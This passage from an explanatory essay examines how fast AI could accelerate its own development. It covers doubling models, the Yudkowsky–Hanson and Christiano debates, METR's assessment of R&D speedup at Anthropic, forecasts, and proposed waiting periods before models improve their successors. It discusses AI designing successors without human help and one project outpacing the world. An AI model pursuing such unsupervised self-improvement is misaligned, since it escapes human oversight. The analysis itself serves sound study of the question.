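Most arguments for a jump rely on the feedback loop Good imagined, in which AI does the research that improves AI. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which this loop compresses many years of progress into months. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, an AI designs and develops its own successor without human help.

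Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on two numbers. Let *f* be how many times faster research becomes each time AI doubles in capability, and let *d* be how many times more research each doubling takes than the one before. Each doubling then takes *d*/*f* times as long as the previous one. The doublings come faster and faster if *d* is smaller than *f*, but more and more slowly if *d* is larger, even though AI keeps getting better at research.

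The table assumes that *f* is 2 and that the first doubling takes 12 months. In the last column, four of those months go to experiments that faster thinking can't shorten. "Capability" means how much useful work the software gets out of the same chips.

| Time taken by | *d* = 1.5 | *d* = 2 | *d* = 2.5 | *d* = 1.5, with 4 months of experiments each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
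| Second doubling | 9 months | 12 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| Fifth doubling | 3.8 months | 12 months | 29 months | 6.5 months |
| Tenth doubling | 27 days | 12 months | 89 months | 4.6 months |
| All ten | 3 years 9 months | 10 years | 33 years | 5 years 10 months |

Ten doublings make the AI 1,024 times as capable. At *d* = 1.5, the last five take less than nine months in total, which would count as a rapid jump. The formula would fit infinitely many doublings into four years, though something outside it would limit progress first. With a modestly different *d*, the same ten doublings would take 33 years, each slower than the last. Nobody knows *d* precisely enough to say which outcome is right.

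Experiments matter because AI researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea works, and that takes scarce computing power. The last column applies *T* = *W*/*s* + *E* to research. A doubling there can never take less than four months, so progress ends up at most three times as fast as it began. That minimum could fall if the company bought more chips or its AI designed better experiments. It could also rise, because larger models may need larger experiments.

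Economists treat this as a question about how easily thinking can replace computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two from data on four AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One version of their calculation gave 2.58, which would allow AI to keep accelerating its own development. Another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, gave roughly zero, which would prevent that acceleration. Data from four companies over a few years are too limited to show which estimate is right.

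*AI 2027* assumes a severe shortage of computing power and still predicts a rapid jump. In its scenario, 300,000 fast AI researchers do as much thinking as 15 million people, but they develop better algorithms only about 50 times faster than normal because they have to share chips for their experiments. That is still about a year of progress every week.

Tom Davidson, who has built several models of the loop, measures its strength by *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. An *r* above 1 corresponds to *d* below 2 in the table. In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden gave *r* a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both fading and explosive growth. They estimated that once AI could do all of this research, it would have a 60% chance of making more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of making ten years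 of progress in one year.

Davidson's earlier model, published in 2023, estimated the time between AI being able to do 20% of cognitive work and being able to do all of it. His best guess was about three years. Much of the difference between this estimate and scenarios that take weeks comes from his earlier starting point, since a model that starts after AI has automated research leaves out the slower years before.

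### Arguments older than the evidence

In 2008, long before anyone could measure such a loop, Yudkowsky debated it with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky compared the loop to the first nuclear reactor, built in 1942. Once each splitting atom caused an average of 1.0006 others to split, the reaction doubled every two minutes. An AI could pass a similar threshold when each self-improvement led to slightly more than one further improvement. Yudkowsky thought a single project might then leave the rest of the world behind in weeks or even hours.

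Hanson expected progress to come from many small inventions that rivals could copy or buy, so no project would get far ahead. He didn't expect change to be slow, though. By his estimate, the world economy had doubled about every 900 years under farming and was doubling every 15 years or so under industry. If another such shift followed the same pattern, the economy might double in a week to a month. Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed less about speed than about whether the rapid growth would occur in one machine or across the whole economy.

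So far Hanson's picture fits better, because several companies have models of similar strength and usually catch up with each other within months. But no company has fully automated its research yet, and Yudkowsky's argument is mainly about what happens after one does.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave another argument for gradual change in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already have started to change the world. Christiano called a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, about six times the present rate, so even in a slow takeoff, world output would grow faster than it ever has.

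Yudkowsky's main counterexample to gradual progress is human evolution. Our brains are only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and have much the same parts, but only humans have built nuclear reactors. Christiano answers that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so their lack of it is weak evidence of what a nearly human mind could do if somebody were trying to make it useful. AI companies are trying very hard to make their systems useful. On this view, a jump is most likely in an ability that companies have neglected, or in one that is worthless until it is complete.

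Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that even very fast research would change the world quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building something useful with it, and getting people to adopt it. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Institutions deliberately adopt new technology slowly where errors can kill people.

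The workplace studies support this argument, since far more code has led to only slightly more software in use. But the argument applies less to a single demonstration, because a laboratory could show that its new model writes an operating system in seconds without anyone else adopting it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies much better to an army's use of robots.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

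The best evidence that the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They did the work of two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic didn't pay METR but supplied free tokens.

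METR's main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR found that Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR drew on other evidence and concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as adding that it would not be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

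METR says it can confidently rule out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the source of the extra speed. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. Researchers told METR that the models mostly assist them and that people still make the most important contributions to training new models.

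The measurement is less certain than the interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable ways of analysing the data. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later improvement.

Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, caution that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and that progress on messier work may be slower. METR also lists reasons why its estimate could be too low, including that progress could speed up again if AI takes over more of the research.

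Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would help other companies go faster. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

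Bot Mutiny describes two further problems. Partway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. A member of METR's team also received a job offer from Anthropic but declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work. According to thezvi, however, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it is unlikely that they found one just because they were looking for it.

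Anthropic's estimates had been approaching the same figure for months. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of that report as less certain. The private version's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it estimated a speedup of at least 1.5, and it later estimated 1.7 for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

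The factor of two matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. On 9 November the company said that Claude Mythos 5.2 had probably not met this threshold, but a day later it told investors that the threshold had been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true, because the second is based on the models Anthropic expects to build. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed an early-warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

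Both a runaway loop and one that levels off could begin with a doubled pace. For example, in the last column of the table, the sixth doubling takes just under six months, about half as long as the first, but the pace can never rise much further. To tell which kind of loop it was seeing, METR would have to watch whether the pace kept rising. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it is not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project. Anthropic redacted the details.

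### How much more the researchers get done

Anthropic's employees report far larger gains than METR measured. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them little thought and individual productivity isn't the same as the company's productivity.

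The two numbers are compatible. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and the rest is unchanged, the work as a whole goes only twice as fast. In a wider survey by METR (2026), the median participant also reported a larger gain in speed than in value, working three times as fast with AI but putting the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR saw tentative reasons to doubt even those figures.

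In February, Anthropic used a survey to support its argument that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence either way.

Counts of code are more objective. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing only for himself, found that under all the standard economic models he used, the figure would imply that coding agents at least doubled a researcher's output.

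Kwa assumes that a line of AI-written code is worth as much as a line of older code. Demirer and colleagues found that releases rose far less than lines of code, which suggests that this assumption may be badly wrong. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September it put the share at under 1% for February 2026 and 26% for August. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest to hand over. A model could lead 90% of the tasks while people still did the 10% that limited the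 pace of the company's research.

Todd had been more cautious earlier in the year, after Anthropic released the first Mythos model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he argued that one unusually good model was not much evidence, and that an unusually large increase in computing power could explain it. METR's later study weakens both objections because it covers several newer models and rules out faster growth in training compute.

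Naam still draws the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's data, in which AI's progress on real research tasks fell well short of METR's trend. He and METR may both be right, because Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on tasks a program can grade but much more slowly on work that depends on choosing good questions. Progress may also differ between the two companies.

### When the measure makes the jump

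Progress can look sudden on one measure and steady on another. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

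Over roughly the same period, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, stayed close to its trend. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. Someone who followed only the puzzles would therefore have seen much more dramatic progress than someone who followed only the index.

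One reason is that many tasks reward only complete success. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 59% of the time solves about 0.5% of such puzzles, while one that gets each step right 95.4% of the time solves about 62%. ARC-AGI-3's scoring is more complicated, but the same effect probably contributes.

A model's score also depends on the software around it. The same Astra model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers.

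Writing an operating system resembles the ten-step puzzle, but with many thousands of steps. If one serious error stops the system from starting, a model could improve steadily for years while failing every time, then suddenly succeed. Epoch's steady trend therefore doesn't rule out a sudden success on this task, and such a success wouldn't mean that AI in general had jumped.

### The latest forecasts and how earlier ones did

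Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from its users, has two questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can do. The easier one requires a system to pass several tests, including a school exam and an old video game. The harder one also requires a robot that can assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition doesn't require a robot but sets a much higher standard, since the AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

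| Forecaster | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Easier AGI question | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Harder AGI question | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Different definitions explain part of the spread, since the two Metaculus questions differ by four years even though mostly the same people answer both. The remaining gap of 15 years or more is harder to explain this way. The Institute's experts may know more about how hard professional work is, while people who answer AI questions on Metaculus for fun may be unusually optimistic about the technology. All four estimates came before METR's November report, so some may have changed since.

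A forecast can depend heavily on one part of a model. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a new model that put fully automated coding about three years later than its earlier one had, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. METR's finding concerns this same stage and lends support to the earlier model. thezvi thinks progress is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI doubles the pace of algorithmic research by about the end of 2026.

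People who agree on the data can still expect different futures. *METR Time Horizons* gives three interpretations of the faster growth in METR's time horizons since 2024. AI may saturate the benchmarks without becoming generally capable, the pace may fall in 2026 or 2027, or AGI may be on course for the late 2020s. Someone who thinks benchmarks miss most of what matters at work will favour the first interpretation, however steep the curve becomes. So far the pace has not fallen, which makes the second interpretation less likely than it was when the essay appeared.

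Forecasters have made large errors in both directions. In 2021 Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, experts put the chance at 8.6% and superforecasters put it at 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. More recently, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi.

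Other forecasters expected progress too soon. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, Anthropic reported that AI wrote just over 80% of the code the company merged.

In these few cases, people underestimated how quickly AI would pass tests and overestimated how quickly it would take over work. That would support Kokotajlo on test performance and Narayanan on the effect on work. But these cases are famous, and a fair record would also have to include thousands of forgotten forecasts.

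Companies can also choose to slow down. On 30 November 2026 Amodei said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He also delayed training the next model by at least six weeks, to January. He thinks models can't yet build their successors alone but may be able to soon.

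The waiting period works like the fixed months in the last column of the table. With a 14-day wait, the loop could produce at most 26 generations of models a year, which would hardly slow it at present. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended would allow only four to six. A rival that doesn't adopt the waiting period could keep going without it.

### What a jump would change in the two claims

A rapid jump would help most with writing an operating system, which took Fable 5.2 eight days. If software became 1,024 times as efficient after ten doublings, and Anthropic used the whole gain to run the same agents faster, the job would take about 11 minutes. Four more doublings would cut that to 42 seconds. In the fastest column of the table, those last four doublings would take less than two months. This is the best case for an operating system in seconds, and if progress followed that column,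 the idea could go from seeming absurd to being achieved within a year.

The calculation assumes that the whole gain goes into speed. More efficient software often lets a company run more copies of a model instead, or run a larger, smarter model at the same speed. The calculation also leaves out the time spent compiling and testing, which a jump would shorten only to the extent that the better model needed fewer tests.

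A jump would mainly improve the robot's software. Companies can load a new controller onto robots they have already built, and Ségas and colleagues' results show how much that alone can achieve. Aim, balance and tactics could all improve within days of a new model's release, but the physical limits of the robot's body would remain at least until a factory built a better one.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also argued over whether one project would leave everyone else behind. If it did, its robot might meet a platoon with today's equipment. If rivals kept up with each other, the soldiers would probably have drones and AI of their own, and the robot's advantage could be smaller than it would be against a platoon today.
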